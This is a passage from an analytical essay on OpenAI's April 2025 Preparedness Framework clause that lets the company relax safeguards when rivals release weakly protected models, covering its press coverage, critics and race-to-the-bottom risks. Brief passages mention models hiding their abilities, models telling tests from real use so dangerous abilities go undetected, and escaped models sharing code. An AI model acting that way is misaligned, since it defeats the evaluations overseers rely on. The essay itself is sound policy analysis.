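Employees have two rights that outsiders lack, which give them some ability to notice and report misuse of the clause. They can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, although OpenAI may limit this for highly sensitive information. They can also report suspected violations internally.

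### The other route, in section 4.2

OpenAI could also respond to a rival's weak safeguards without using section 4.3. Before OpenAI releases any High model, the advisory group has to judge whether the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Section 4.2 lists four factors for this judgment. Three concern OpenAI's own model: how capable it is, what harm it could cause, and how well its safeguards work. The fourth is "the baseline risk from other deployments", which the group judges by reviewing other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards.

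| | Section 4.3 | Section 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival models that count | Developed or released | Deployed |
| Evidence | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" it | A review, with public evidence of safeguards |
| Decision | Safeguards required in a capability area | Whether one deployment is safe enough |
| Test of risk | No meaningful increase overall | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Duty to announce an adjustment | Yes | No |
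| Must stay stricter than the rival | Yes | No |

The advisory group might be unsure about a new model because its monitoring catches most dangerous requests but misses some, and the members disagree about whether that is good enough. If a rival then releases a similar model with worse monitoring, the members may agree that the new model's remaining risk adds little to the danger that already exists, and recommend release. OpenAI would not have adjusted any requirement, because the requirement was always that safeguards be sufficient. It could therefore truthfully say that it had never used section 4.3 and had nothing to acknowledge.

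This is possible because "sufficiently" has no fixed meaning. AI Lab Watch complains that OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that its safeguards work. For misuse, OpenAI lists examples of safeguards and tests but says they are not a definitive checklist. An outsider would find it very hard to tell that the company had accepted less than it would have a month earlier. For security, however, OpenAI lists practices that it "will require" for High models, such as strong multi-factor authentication. Dropping one of those would be a clearer departure from the framework, and OpenAI would probably need section 4.3 to justify it.

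One objection to this reading is that it would make section 4.3 almost useless. OpenAI is unlikely to have written three conditions for relaxing safeguards if it thought an earlier passage let it avoid them. A reader who assumes good faith would apply section 4.3 whenever a rival's conduct is the reason for weaker protection. Baseline risk could also be a reason for caution, for example if attackers could combine OpenAI's model with a rival's to do something that neither model could do alone.

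OpenAI's general transparency promise also offers some protection. For major deployments, it promises to publish its reasons for deploying and any other decisive context about the model's development or capabilities. For models beyond the High threshold, it will also describe the safeguards. If a rival's weak monitoring were decisive, OpenAI ought to mention it. But OpenAI may redact or summarise these disclosures where necessary, for instance to protect intellectual property, and it could easily leave a contributing factor out of a summary.

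So when a decision is close, section 4.2 could have much the same effect as the clause, without an announcement. It would be a poor basis for a large and obvious cut in safeguards. Google DeepMind's release criteria of September 2025 work similarly.

### The December 2023 version and the 2026 documents

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had no clause of this kind. It mentions other developers only where it credits organisations that had published similar policies and encourages the rest of the industry to follow. Williams and colleagues also found no comparison with competitors' models in that version. OpenAI did compare its models with existing tools, but its examples were textbooks and search engines.

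The 2023 rules were also simpler. OpenAI scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after applying safeguards. It would deploy a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or below, and continue developing one only if that score was high or below. A rival's release did not affect these limits. To relax them because of a competitor, OpenAI would have had to change the policy, which leadership could do unless the board overruled it. Since April 2025, OpenAI has been able to do this without changing the policy.

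Largely the same people were in charge in 2023. The advisory group made recommendations, leadership made decisions, and the board could reverse them. But OpenAI then promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations and safeguards. In 2025, it promised outside testing only where it judged that a deployment warranted it. AI Lab Watch calls the new wording weaker but more honest because, in its author's view, OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise. An auditor would have been well placed to notice if OpenAI relaxed its safeguards under section 4.2.

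In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with Californian and European rules. The new framework has no clause about competitors, but it did not cancel the clause in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and the new document refers readers to the older one for details of how the company makes deployment decisions.

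That September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identified Astra as the company's first model with Critical cyber capability. OpenAI said that Astra required stronger safeguards. The post still linked to the April 2025 update, although OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) had reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It was therefore no longer a remote question what the clause would permit OpenAI to do if a rival had a Critical model.

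## How the press reported OpenAI's clause

News outlets noticed OpenAI's clause quickly. TechCrunch and Business Insider put it in their headlines, as did Euronews three days after OpenAI published it. Those headlines correctly conveyed that OpenAI might change its safety rules because of a rival. Reporters were much less reliable on the limits OpenAI had set. Euronews quoted every limit in OpenAI's announcement, a trade newsletter listed them all but got one wrong, two other outlets mentioned only one or two, and Fortune left them all out.

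### Who covered it, and how prominently

OpenAI published the new framework around noon on April 15, 2025, shortly after the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely had asked the company for comment on another story. That story, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, reported that the head of OpenAI's preparedness work had left the role weeks earlier. Lovely read the new framework before publishing and noted that OpenAI had not named the members of its Safety Advisory Group. He also warned that competition would probably push companies to release models faster and with fewer safeguards, but he did not mention that OpenAI had just set out when a competitor's conduct could lead it to lower its own safeguards.

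Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* appeared the same day and does not mention the clause either. It covers the new research categories, such as models that hide their abilities, and the end of the "low" and "medium" risk levels. It also reports that OpenAI would stop evaluating how persuasive its models are.

This omission is more surprising because Axios had interviewed Sandhini Agarwal, whom it described as a safety researcher. According to Obsolete, she also chaired the Safety Advisory Group. She was one of the people best placed to explain how OpenAI would confirm that a rival's safeguards were weaker than its own. The framework did not explain this, and Axios printed no explanation from her.

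The next day, Goldman and Kahn opened their Fortune article with the removal of persuasion. They mentioned the clause in the third paragraph but did not quote it until the fourteenth of twenty. Euronews made the clause the main subject of *OpenAI says it could ‘adjust’ AI model safeguards* (2025).

Three smaller outlets also covered the clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* gives it one sentence in the middle of a general summary. *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*, from the digital policy site Digital Watch, mentions it in the subheading. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, from the trade newsletter AiNews, gives it its own section, headed "The Competitive Clause".

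| Outlet | Date in 2025 | Where the clause appears | Conditions reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | April 15 | Nowhere | None |
| Obsolete | April 15 | Nowhere | None |
| Fortune (Goldman and Kahn) | April 16 | Third paragraph; quoted in the fourteenth | None |
| Euronews | April 18 | Headline | All four from OpenAI's blog post |
| The Decoder | April | One sentence, mid-article | Overall risk must not increase |
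| Digital Watch | April | Subheading | Caution and public transparency |
| AiNews | April | Hinted at in the headline; own section | All four, one of them wrongly |

None of these outlets compared the clause with another company's.

Fortune had a decent reason to lead with persuasion. OpenAI immediately stopped testing new models for it before release, whereas the clause only permitted something OpenAI might do later. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* was the first safety report under the new framework. It reports that the Safety Advisory Group found that neither model reached the High threshold in any of the three tracked areas, so neither needed the safeguards that the clause would let OpenAI relax.

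Still, the clause would matter more as models became more dangerous, and it was relevant to every other promise in the framework. Outlets that put it in the headline arguably judged better what would be important a year later.

### Reporting from the blog post

The news outlets that quoted the clause took their wording from OpenAI's blog post, not from the framework. Goldman and Kahn quoted a sentence that they said critics had objected to in the framework, but the sentence is from the post. AiNews gave the section's title as "Responding to shifts in the frontier landscape", which is a heading from the post. In the framework, the section is called "Marginal risk".

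This mattered because OpenAI had simplified the clause in the post. None of these outlets reported that a rival could trigger the clause with a model it had built but not released. They also didn't mention that the clause was restricted to one capability area, or that OpenAI promised to share information showing that its safeguards were stricter. The first omission made the clause look narrower than it is, and the other two made it look looser.

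OpenAI deserves some of the blame, since a company's announcement is an obvious source for a reporter on deadline. But section 4.3 is less than half a page long, and a reporter could have read it in two minutes.

Fortune's quotation was misleading because it left out the limits OpenAI put on the clause. OpenAI wrote in the post that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn quoted that sentence accurately but omitted the next one, which begins with "However" and lists the four things OpenAI would do first or continue to do.

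Euronews published the most useful of the general news reports because it quoted both sentences, but it paraphrased them poorly. It wrote that if another company released a model that posed a threat, OpenAI "could do the same" after confirming that the risk landscape had changed. That would mean releasing a dangerous model without protections, whereas OpenAI had promised to remain more protective than the other company. A careful reader could correct the error from the quotation a few lines later. Euronews also wrote that OpenAI sorted risks into low, medium, high and critical, although the company had just abolished the lower two levels.

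The Decoder wrote that OpenAI could adjust its requirements as long as overall risk did not increase. OpenAI's actual condition is less strict, because it says risk must not "meaningfully" increase, which allows a small increase.

Digital Watch summarized the conditions as an assurance that OpenAI would make any changes cautiously and with public transparency. It left out the company's promise to stay stricter than the rival, which is the only condition that sets a minimum.

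AiNews did mention a minimum but misstated it, writing that OpenAI would keep its safeguards more protective than the "industry norm". Suppose four developers protect their most capable models well and a fifth barely protects its model. The clause only requires OpenAI to do better than the fifth, while AiNews' version would require it to do better than a typical developer, a far stronger promise. Alicia Shapiro, the newsletter's marketing chief, disclosed that she had written the article with help from ChatGPT, OpenAI's own product. There is no way to tell whether she or the chatbot made the mistake.

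### Fortune's claim about "critical risk"

Goldman and Kahn made the boldest statement about the clause, writing in Fortune that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that presented a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

Some reporters correctly wrote that OpenAI had extended the clause to models with Critical capability. A rival's reckless release could therefore lead OpenAI to release a Critical model with weaker safeguards than it would otherwise have required. Reporters at other outlets wrote only of "high-risk" systems and did not make this clear.

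However, a rival's similar model triggers the clause only if the rival failed to apply comparable safeguards. If a competitor released a Critical model with excellent safeguards, the clause would not let OpenAI relax its own.

Fortune's sentence is also misleading about what OpenAI may do once a rival has triggered the clause. If OpenAI meets the conditions, it may change the level of safeguards it requires, but it would still have to decide whether the model was safe enough to release under the adjusted requirements.

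OpenAI's ordinary rules let it release a Critical model, whatever its rivals do, if it judges that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk during development and after release. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, drew attention to this in his review. He understood that OpenAI planned to keep releasing models past the High and even the Critical threshold and to rely on safeguards to keep them safe. This alarmed him because he knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate for Critical capabilities. On his reading, Fortune's sentence understates OpenAI's freedom, since the company could release such a model even if every competitor behaved well.

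Goldman and Kahn also wrote that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk". That promise, made in 2023, applied to a model's score after safeguards. The 2025 thresholds are based on what a model can do without safeguards, which OpenAI tests using versions of its models that rarely refuse requests. In 2023, a model that knew a lot about pathogens but had very good filters might have scored high before safeguards and medium after them, so OpenAI could have released it. The same model would have High capability under the 2025 thresholds, and OpenAI could still release it. Fortune compared the two scales directly, which made the change look bigger than it was.

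Mowshowitz called this change a rather large retreat from OpenAI's earlier commitments. But he also concluded that it made little practical difference, because under both versions OpenAI would respond to a high risk by adding safeguards until the risk was acceptable. He doubted that the safeguards would work in either case.

Fortune could have described the clause accurately without using much more space. It could have said that OpenAI may weaken the safeguards it requires, even for its most dangerous models, if a rival has a similarly dangerous model with worse protection. It would also have had to say that OpenAI must stay stricter than that rival and announce the change, and that OpenAI itself judges whether the change adds meaningful risk.

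### Who criticised the clause

Fortune printed comments on the clause from two critics. One was Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's existence. In a statement that Fortune added to the article after publication, he said "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He accused companies of openly racing to build AI systems that nobody could control, despite admitting the risks.

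Tegmark's printed statement does not refer to the clause or to OpenAI specifically. It reads as a comment on the clause only because Goldman and Kahn placed it directly after their quotation. He may well have been answering a question about the clause, but readers did not learn what he thought of its terms.

The other critic was Gary Marcus, whom Fortune described as a longtime critic of OpenAI. He did discuss the clause, and he also thought it signaled a race to the bottom. He believed it showed that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone", and that competitive pressure rather than safety drove the company's decisions.

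Marcus's first point is sound, because OpenAI had written that its requirements could change in response to another developer's behaviour. His second point may be true, but the clause is weak evidence for it. OpenAI had not used the clause, and a company governed only by competitive pressure would have had little reason to promise to announce any adjustment and stay stricter than its rival.

OpenAI said it made that last promise to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." Fortune quoted two critics who used the phrase to accuse OpenAI of joining such a race, but it didn't report that the company had adopted a condition meant to prevent one. Neither critic's quoted comments addressed the fair question of whether the condition would work.

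Other people in the same articles criticised different changes. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was referring to fine-tuning, or training a finished model further for a particular purpose. In 2023 OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned for misuse, which better show what a determined attacker could achieve. In the new framework, OpenAI gives fine-tuning as an example of how to test a model if it plans to release the weights.

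Adler's criticism was fairly mild. He was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, and thought it better to withdraw a commitment than to keep it and ignore it. He wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had withdrawn this one. According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI had already been ignoring the commitment.

Euronews put the clause in its headline and used a former OpenAI employee's phrase about quietly reducing commitments as a subheading further down. Anyone who skimmed the article could easily have misread him as accusing OpenAI of quietly introducing the clause. Digital Watch caused similar confusion by describing the clause and then mentioning twelve former employees who had supported a legal case against OpenAI. They were worried about the company's planned restructuring and had filed their brief the week before the clause appeared.

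Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, raised two concerns that did not involve rivals. She told Fortune that it would be troubling if companies downgraded particular risks just as their systems were getting close to posing them. Axios had reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" on persuasion when the company stopped measuring it, which supports her concern. Bogen also objected that OpenAI and others used technical definitions of a "frontier" model to avoid publishing safety evaluations. But she thought it useful that companies explained their risk management in public at all.

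Most of the outside experts in Fortune's article commented on persuasion. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called downgrading it a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. An anonymous safety researcher defended the downgrade, arguing that the risk from persuasion is hard to measure before release and vaguer than the risk of a biological attack. Nobody in the article defended the clause, although there was a reasonable case for it.

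### Shortened tests and a missing report

Two other stories about OpenAI were in the news that week, and they made the clause look like part of a pattern.

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) appeared on April 11, four days before the clause. It relayed to a general audience a new Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models when it had once given them months. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3. It adds that people involved in the work described it as less thorough than before and short of resources, and said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called the new schedule reckless, and City AM used the word in its headline, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’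 AI push*.

Critics also complained about what OpenAI tested. It had run its specialised misuse tests, which involve fine-tuning, only on older and less capable models. Some tests used "checkpoints", versions of a model from before its training ended, and a former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said that automated tests had given the company a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

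When Obsolete asked about the Financial Times report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the new framework and described the company's safety practices as "really rigorous". The framework supports the move to automation. OpenAI said in its blog post that it was now improving models more often and needed tests that could keep up, alongside slower expert reviews.

The testing story was stronger evidence that competition was affecting safety at OpenAI than the clause was. The company had reportedly already cut its testing time, and people involved in the testing gave competition as the reason. OpenAI did not need the clause to do this. Section 4.3 covers the safeguards that OpenAI requires for dangerous models, and the company does not have to confirm anything about a rival, or announce anything, before it spends less time on testing.

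The press also reported that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 on April 14 without the safety report that usually accompanies a new model. The company told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate report. Obsolete noted that OpenAI had also released deep research weeks before publishing its safety report, in which the company called the system a frontier model. Euronews asked OpenAI about the missing GPT-4.1 report but had received no reply by publication.

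The label matters because OpenAI applies the new framework to "every frontier model" it plans to release publicly. The framework also covers smaller updates if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. OpenAI therefore has considerable freedom to choose which models go through the full framework.

If OpenAI ever lowered its safeguards because of a rival, outsiders would want to compare its evidence that it was still stricter with the company's ordinary safety reports. They would have much less information for that comparison if OpenAI published a report late or decided that a model did not need one. None of the news outlets made this connection, although several covered the clause and the missing report in the same article.

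### Specialist newsletters

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch and Mowshowitz, the writers who examined the framework most closely, were less critical of the clause than Fortune's critics were, though both were harsh about the framework as a whole. Stein-Perlman published his review the day the framework came out, and Mowshowitz published his after trying o3. Both worked from the framework itself, with Mowshowitz quoting the clause in full and Stein-Perlman quoting OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival.

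Stein-Perlman approved of the section, but he was also unworried by it because he thought the framework too weak to constrain OpenAI anyway. If a company can do what it likes under the normal rules, an exception to them makes very little difference to the public. He was more concerned that some of the evidence OpenAI proposed for a model's good behaviour was poor.

thezvi headed his discussion "But Mom, Everyone Is Doing It", and was more reluctant. He accepted the basic argument that some precautions stop reducing risk once another company has made them pointless, and that dropping them is then reasonable. He also liked the incentives, since a company that releases a dangerous model carelessly gains less from it if its competitors may follow. But he thought that this would work only if everyone could agree on which capabilities are dangerous.

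Mowshowitz added an objection that did not appear in the news reports. He argued that even if the clause applies, OpenAI would probably be wise to keep its precautions out of self-interest. In his view, OpenAI should not be reckless just because Meta, xAI or DeepSeek is, and it should have a robust business reason before relaxing anything. This weakens the commercial case for such clauses, since a competitor's worse filters will not save the reputation of a company that causes a disaster.

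He was much more upset that OpenAI had dropped persuasion as a category, and Fortune's editors had similar priorities. He asked o3 to assess OpenAI's reasons, and it answered that they were coherent but unconvincing and recommended restoring the category.

The newsletters and Fortune's critics probably differed partly because of the conditions OpenAI attached to the clause. Someone who sees only that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements will naturally take this as a way to avoid them, while someone who has also read that OpenAI must announce the change and remain stricter than the rival has something to approve of. Still, the conditions did not make either newsletter writer trust the company, and Mowshowitz expected its leaders to do whatever they wanted.

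The specialist newsletter Transformer, many of whose readers work on AI policy, did not mention the clause in its late-April issue, *I summarised the AI Action Plan comments for you*. The issue did report the departure of OpenAI's preparedness chief and the larger role of the Safety Advisory Group. It was the newsletter's first issue after a break and concentrated on the latest news, so the omission is weak evidence of what its editor thought of the clause.

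### What the coverage missed

Neither the news reports in the table nor the newsletters mentioned the similar condition that Google DeepMind had published ten weeks earlier, or Anthropic's footnote of October 2024.

Some of these writers also discussed other companies' safety practices. Lovely criticised Google in the same article for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Mowshowitz wrote that he would try to point out where other companies did the things he was criticising. He compared OpenAI's policy with Google's on security, Anthropic's on matching safeguards to risks, and Meta's on which harms to count, but he did not compare the clause with anything in other companies' policies.

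Reporters did not compare OpenAI's clause with two other leading developers' versions, so it looked like OpenAI's own idea, and people could easily explain it by what they already believed about the company. Marcus could present it as one more broken promise from a company he had criticised for years. Comparing the three texts would have given reporters a bigger story, because all three developers had independently reserved the right to relax their safeguards if others did. Reporters would also have found that only OpenAI's version promised to stay stricter than the rival, which was rather more favourable to OpenAI than the coverage it got.

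The press also didn't mention the baseline-risk factor in section 4.2. This omission is easier to excuse, because the factor is a single item in a list, OpenAI left it out of the blog post, and its importance is clear only to someone who compares it with section 4.3. But the omission could mislead readers of even the better articles. Euronews and Digital Watch both reported that OpenAI would be open about any adjustment. Their readers could reasonably have concluded that the public would always hear about it if a rival's weak safeguards influenced OpenAI, which the framework does not guarantee.

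These articles are not all of the coverage. Only a proper archive search would show whether the New York Times, the Guardian, Reuters, Bloomberg, Wired or The Verge reported the clause, or whether the Financial Times followed its testing story with one about the framework.

It is also unclear how long journalists stayed interested. Researchers were still discussing the clause that October, when GovAI published a comparison of thirteen policies that covers it. In December 2025 Bloomberg ran a short item by Coulton (2025), *OpenAI*, which reported that the company was now planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk. It mentioned stronger models for defensive cybersecurity, training to handle harmful requests safely, and a new advisory council of security experts. The item does not mention the clause, but it is only a few bullet points long and had little room for the framework's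 exceptions. The clause was more relevant by then than in April, because a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards that OpenAI could later decide to relax.

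## Whether such clauses feed a race to the bottom

In a race to the bottom, one company cuts its safety testing to release models sooner, and its competitors cut theirs to keep up. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, says that each company usually invests less in safety than it would prefer and ends up in about the same position relative to the others. The critics Fortune quoted saw such a race under way but did not explain how a clause like OpenAI's would speed it up.

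A slow build-up of risk seems more likely than a sudden collapse in standards. Several developers could each relax a safeguard for a reason that looks sound, and the total risk could rise a lot without anyone deciding that it should. OpenAI's conditions would help stop companies from undercutting one another but would do very little about this build-up.

### The case for the clauses

Williams and colleagues found that, of the companies that compare themselves with rivals, only OpenAI and Anthropic explain why in their policies. OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected model would "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards", and Anthropic gives similar reasoning in a footnote.

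The argument for letting developers relax safeguards when rivals do is serious. Strict safeguards against biological misuse can also block biologists with legitimate questions, and they take up the time of safety staff, who could perhaps do more good elsewhere if the safeguards no longer protect many people.

A clause can also be more honest than an unconditional promise. A company that sees its safeguards as burdensome and pointless will probably drop them eventually, even if it has promised not to, and the public is better off knowing this in advance. AI Lab Watch made a similar point about OpenAI. But this argument only supports clauses that require the company to disclose when it uses them. OpenAI accepted such a requirement, as Anthropic did in 2024. Google DeepMind did not, so outsiders might never learn that it had used its clause.

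An announcement would also warn the public. If OpenAI said it was relaxing its biological safeguards because another company had released a dangerous model without proper protection, governments would hear about that model from people well qualified to judge it. But this benefit comes entirely from the duty to disclose, which a company could accept without permitting itself to relax any safeguards.

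### When a rival's model makes a safeguard pointless

The argument from total risk assumes that attackers would use the rival's model anyway. Williams and colleagues list three things that would have to be true, supposing that the two models are equally capable:

- Attackers know about the rival's model. The researchers call this questionable, because information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, and an attacker might simply try a better-known one.
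- Attackers can switch easily. This is questionable too. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but someone used to a commercial chatbot may struggle to set up a downloadable model that needs a lot of computing power.
- Attackers gain nothing from using both models together. The researchers think this unlikely, since one model may be good at a step where the other is weak.

Attackers need to know about a rival's model before they can misuse it, so a public warning could help them. If OpenAI announced which model gave real help with pathogens and had poor safeguards, attackers would learn this too. OpenAI's clause does not require it to name the rival, but a vague announcement would be less useful to governments.

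The argument hardly works for loss of control, just as it worked poorly for deceptive alignment in Google's framework. Williams and colleagues write that if one model has a 1 percent chance of a loss-of-control event, a second such model could double that probability, and that escaped models might exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour. OpenAI's clause nevertheless covers AI self-improvement on the same terms as biological weapons.

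A company whose contribution really is negligible may still be responsible for the harm. Williams and colleagues imagine someone who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without it, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. A developer that installed a safeguard and later weakened it would find it particularly hard to defend itself, because it could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

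Virus research offers a closer comparison. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* describes a hypothetical laboratory so careless that it has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that the existence of other careless laboratories would not make this acceptable. Williams and colleagues point out that people in biosecurity do occasionally argue that one more laboratory adds relatively little risk if several already work with a virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, and AI developers had no comparable regulation in October 2025.

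A commenter on the post defends the developers by arguing that they justify their work as improving the odds of a good future, not as adding only a little risk. That may be a reason to build a model, but it is a poor reason to weaken the model's safeguards, since a company that hopes to improve the odds by being careful loses some of that advantage when it becomes less careful.

### A worked example

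The following numbers are invented. A rival releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, which adds 1.0 percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. Five careful developers have similar models. Each adds 0.05 points with full safeguards and 0.20 points with reduced ones, and the total risk is the sum.

| What the five careful developers do | Risk from the rival | Risk from the five | Total |
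|---|---|---|---|
| All keep full safeguards | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| One reduces its safeguards | 1.0 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| All reduce their safeguards | 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A developer that considers only its own decision sees a risk increase of 0.15 points, which may look small next to the careless rival's 1.0. If all five developers reason this way, it raises their combined risk by 0.75 points, to the same level as that of the rival whose behaviour they used as an excuse.

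The example also partly supports the case for the clauses. If all five companies keep their full safeguards, the rival still accounts for four-fifths of the total, and the others cannot bring the total below 1.0. If nearly all attackers would use the rival's model anyway, the increase from reduced safeguards would be far less than 0.15, perhaps too small to matter even when five companies reduce theirs. The size of the increase therefore depends heavily on how readily attackers switch models.

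It is unclear how OpenAI's condition that an adjustment must not "meaningfully" increase overall risk would apply here. Each of the five could go ahead if the smallest meaningful increase were 0.2 points, but none could if it were 0.1. OpenAI also only has to assess the effect of its own adjustment, so it could meet the condition without counting what the other four had done or were about to do.

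A test in relative terms would be worse, because the same relaxation looks smaller when more companies have already made it. The first developer to relax raises the total from 1.25 to 1.40 points, or by 12 percent, while the fifth raises it from 1.85 to 2.00, or by 8 percent. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute figures for a related reason: a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

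The distortion becomes extreme when the risks are large. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing a disaster, a figure taken from the discussion under *marginal risk is bs*. Any two make a disaster 96 percent likely, and the third raises this to 99.2 percent. The third could truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, although it is as dangerous as each of the others.

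OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's is too easy to meet. All five developers meet it at 0.20 points each. They would still meet it at 0.40 points each, for a joint increase of 1.75 points, if their safeguards were slightly better than the rival's.

If every developer made and kept the promise to stay stricter than whichever company it cited, two careful companies could not take turns undercutting each other. None of the five could relax its safeguards to the level of the worst developer's, though that level would still determine how far they could go.

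Williams and colleagues distinguish a race to the bottom, in which one defector triggers a rapid fall in standards, from a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each company makes a small, defensible change and nobody notices the total change. The example of the five developers is closer to the boiling frog dynamic. They report that even the industry's own Frontier Model Forum has warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

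*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall risk. Growth in the example is linear because each developer adds the same 0.15 points. It would be exponential if each developer added a fixed percentage of the current total, because each increase would make the next one larger.

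Downloadable models make a gradual relaxing of safeguards hard to reverse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that a developer can publish the weights of a closed model at any time but cannot take published weights back. If other companies use such a model as a baseline for their own, it stays in that baseline even if its developer later regrets releasing it.

One fix would be to limit the combined increase in risk since the rival's release. With a limit of 0.2 points, only one of the five developers could reduce its safeguards. Someone would have to track the total, and the companies would have to agree on who could use the allowance. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends steps in this direction, namely that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about risk factors, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by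 the time it becomes unacceptable.

### Whether following a rival deters it

A company could also defend its clause as a deterrent. thezvi argued that a careless developer gains less from a dangerous release if its competitors may follow. But this is a weak form of punishment, because when OpenAI responds to a rival's weak safeguards by weakening its own, most of the harm falls on the public. A retaliatory tariff, by comparison, hurts exporters in the country that started the dispute.

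If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards in response to a rival, the rival loses only the customers it gained by being laxer, and probably not all of them, because OpenAI has promised to stay stricter than the rival. A rival that gives its model away has even less to lose.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned in 2024 that if companies took their competitors' expected systems into account, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. OpenAI's clause avoids the worst of this risk by requiring confirmation that a rival has acted. Anthropic's October 2024 footnote did not avoid it, because the footnote also applied when a rival was only on track to cross a threshold.

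Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to a rival's risk-taking with their own. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster and offered a chance to catch up. Their choices depended on the opponent's earlier moves and on who was ahead, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A model with a small set of conditional strategies reproduced the pattern.

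Participants in a game do not have a board, lawyers or a reputation to protect, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a real company would relax its safeguards. The finding about position seems the most relevant to the clauses, because a company that has fallen behind has the strongest motive to conclude that its rival's safeguards are inadequate, and OpenAI's clause leaves that judgement to OpenAI. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overestimate their own safety measures and underestimate their competitors', and that commercial pressure could strengthen both tendencies.

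Secrecy about capabilities also makes it harder for rival firms to sustain a slower pace, according to a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh that Gan cites. In the model, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the danger of a disaster. They can go on racing forever if the danger is low but not if it is high.

Models' real capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A developer that struggles to test its own model will find it even harder to confirm what a rival's model can do.

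### What the graders said about the clauses

Researchers who assessed whole safety policies mostly treated the clauses as a side issue. Coggins and colleagues rated the strength of passages in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, using a method more often applied to physical objects and software. They looked at what the framework means for the CEO, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. They also compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks into 24 categories, and found that OpenAI gave low priority to evaluating 21 of those categories.

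Coggins and colleagues place the clause in the category "competitive dynamics" but describe its force inconsistently. They use "encourages" in an endnote and "allows" in their main findings. In their table of risks, they write that the framework "requests" some research on the subject, although the clause contains no such request.

Coggins and colleagues also write that OpenAI's attention to competitors supports the hypothesis that developers will race to the bottom without outside regulation. The support is weak because a race requires several companies to react to one another, and OpenAI's policy shows only what one company has permitted itself to do. They acknowledge that they analysed a single policy and did not examine what it means for other developers, which would matter most for judging whether a race is likely.

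The December 2025 evaluation of AI providers' safety frameworks, later updated, scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

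None of the 65 criteria asks whether a company's safeguards depend on its rivals. The evaluators instead discuss the clauses in their comments:

- They write that OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses tie standards to industry practice rather than to absolute levels of risk. The comment concerns a criterion on whether safeguards keep risk within a stated limit, where OpenAI scored 25 percent and Anthropic 10.
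- They lowered Google DeepMind's score for defining acceptable risk, partly because its September 2025 framework lets it justify a release by comparison with competitors.
- They warn that when one company lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too, and suggest that companies may need some way to coordinate.

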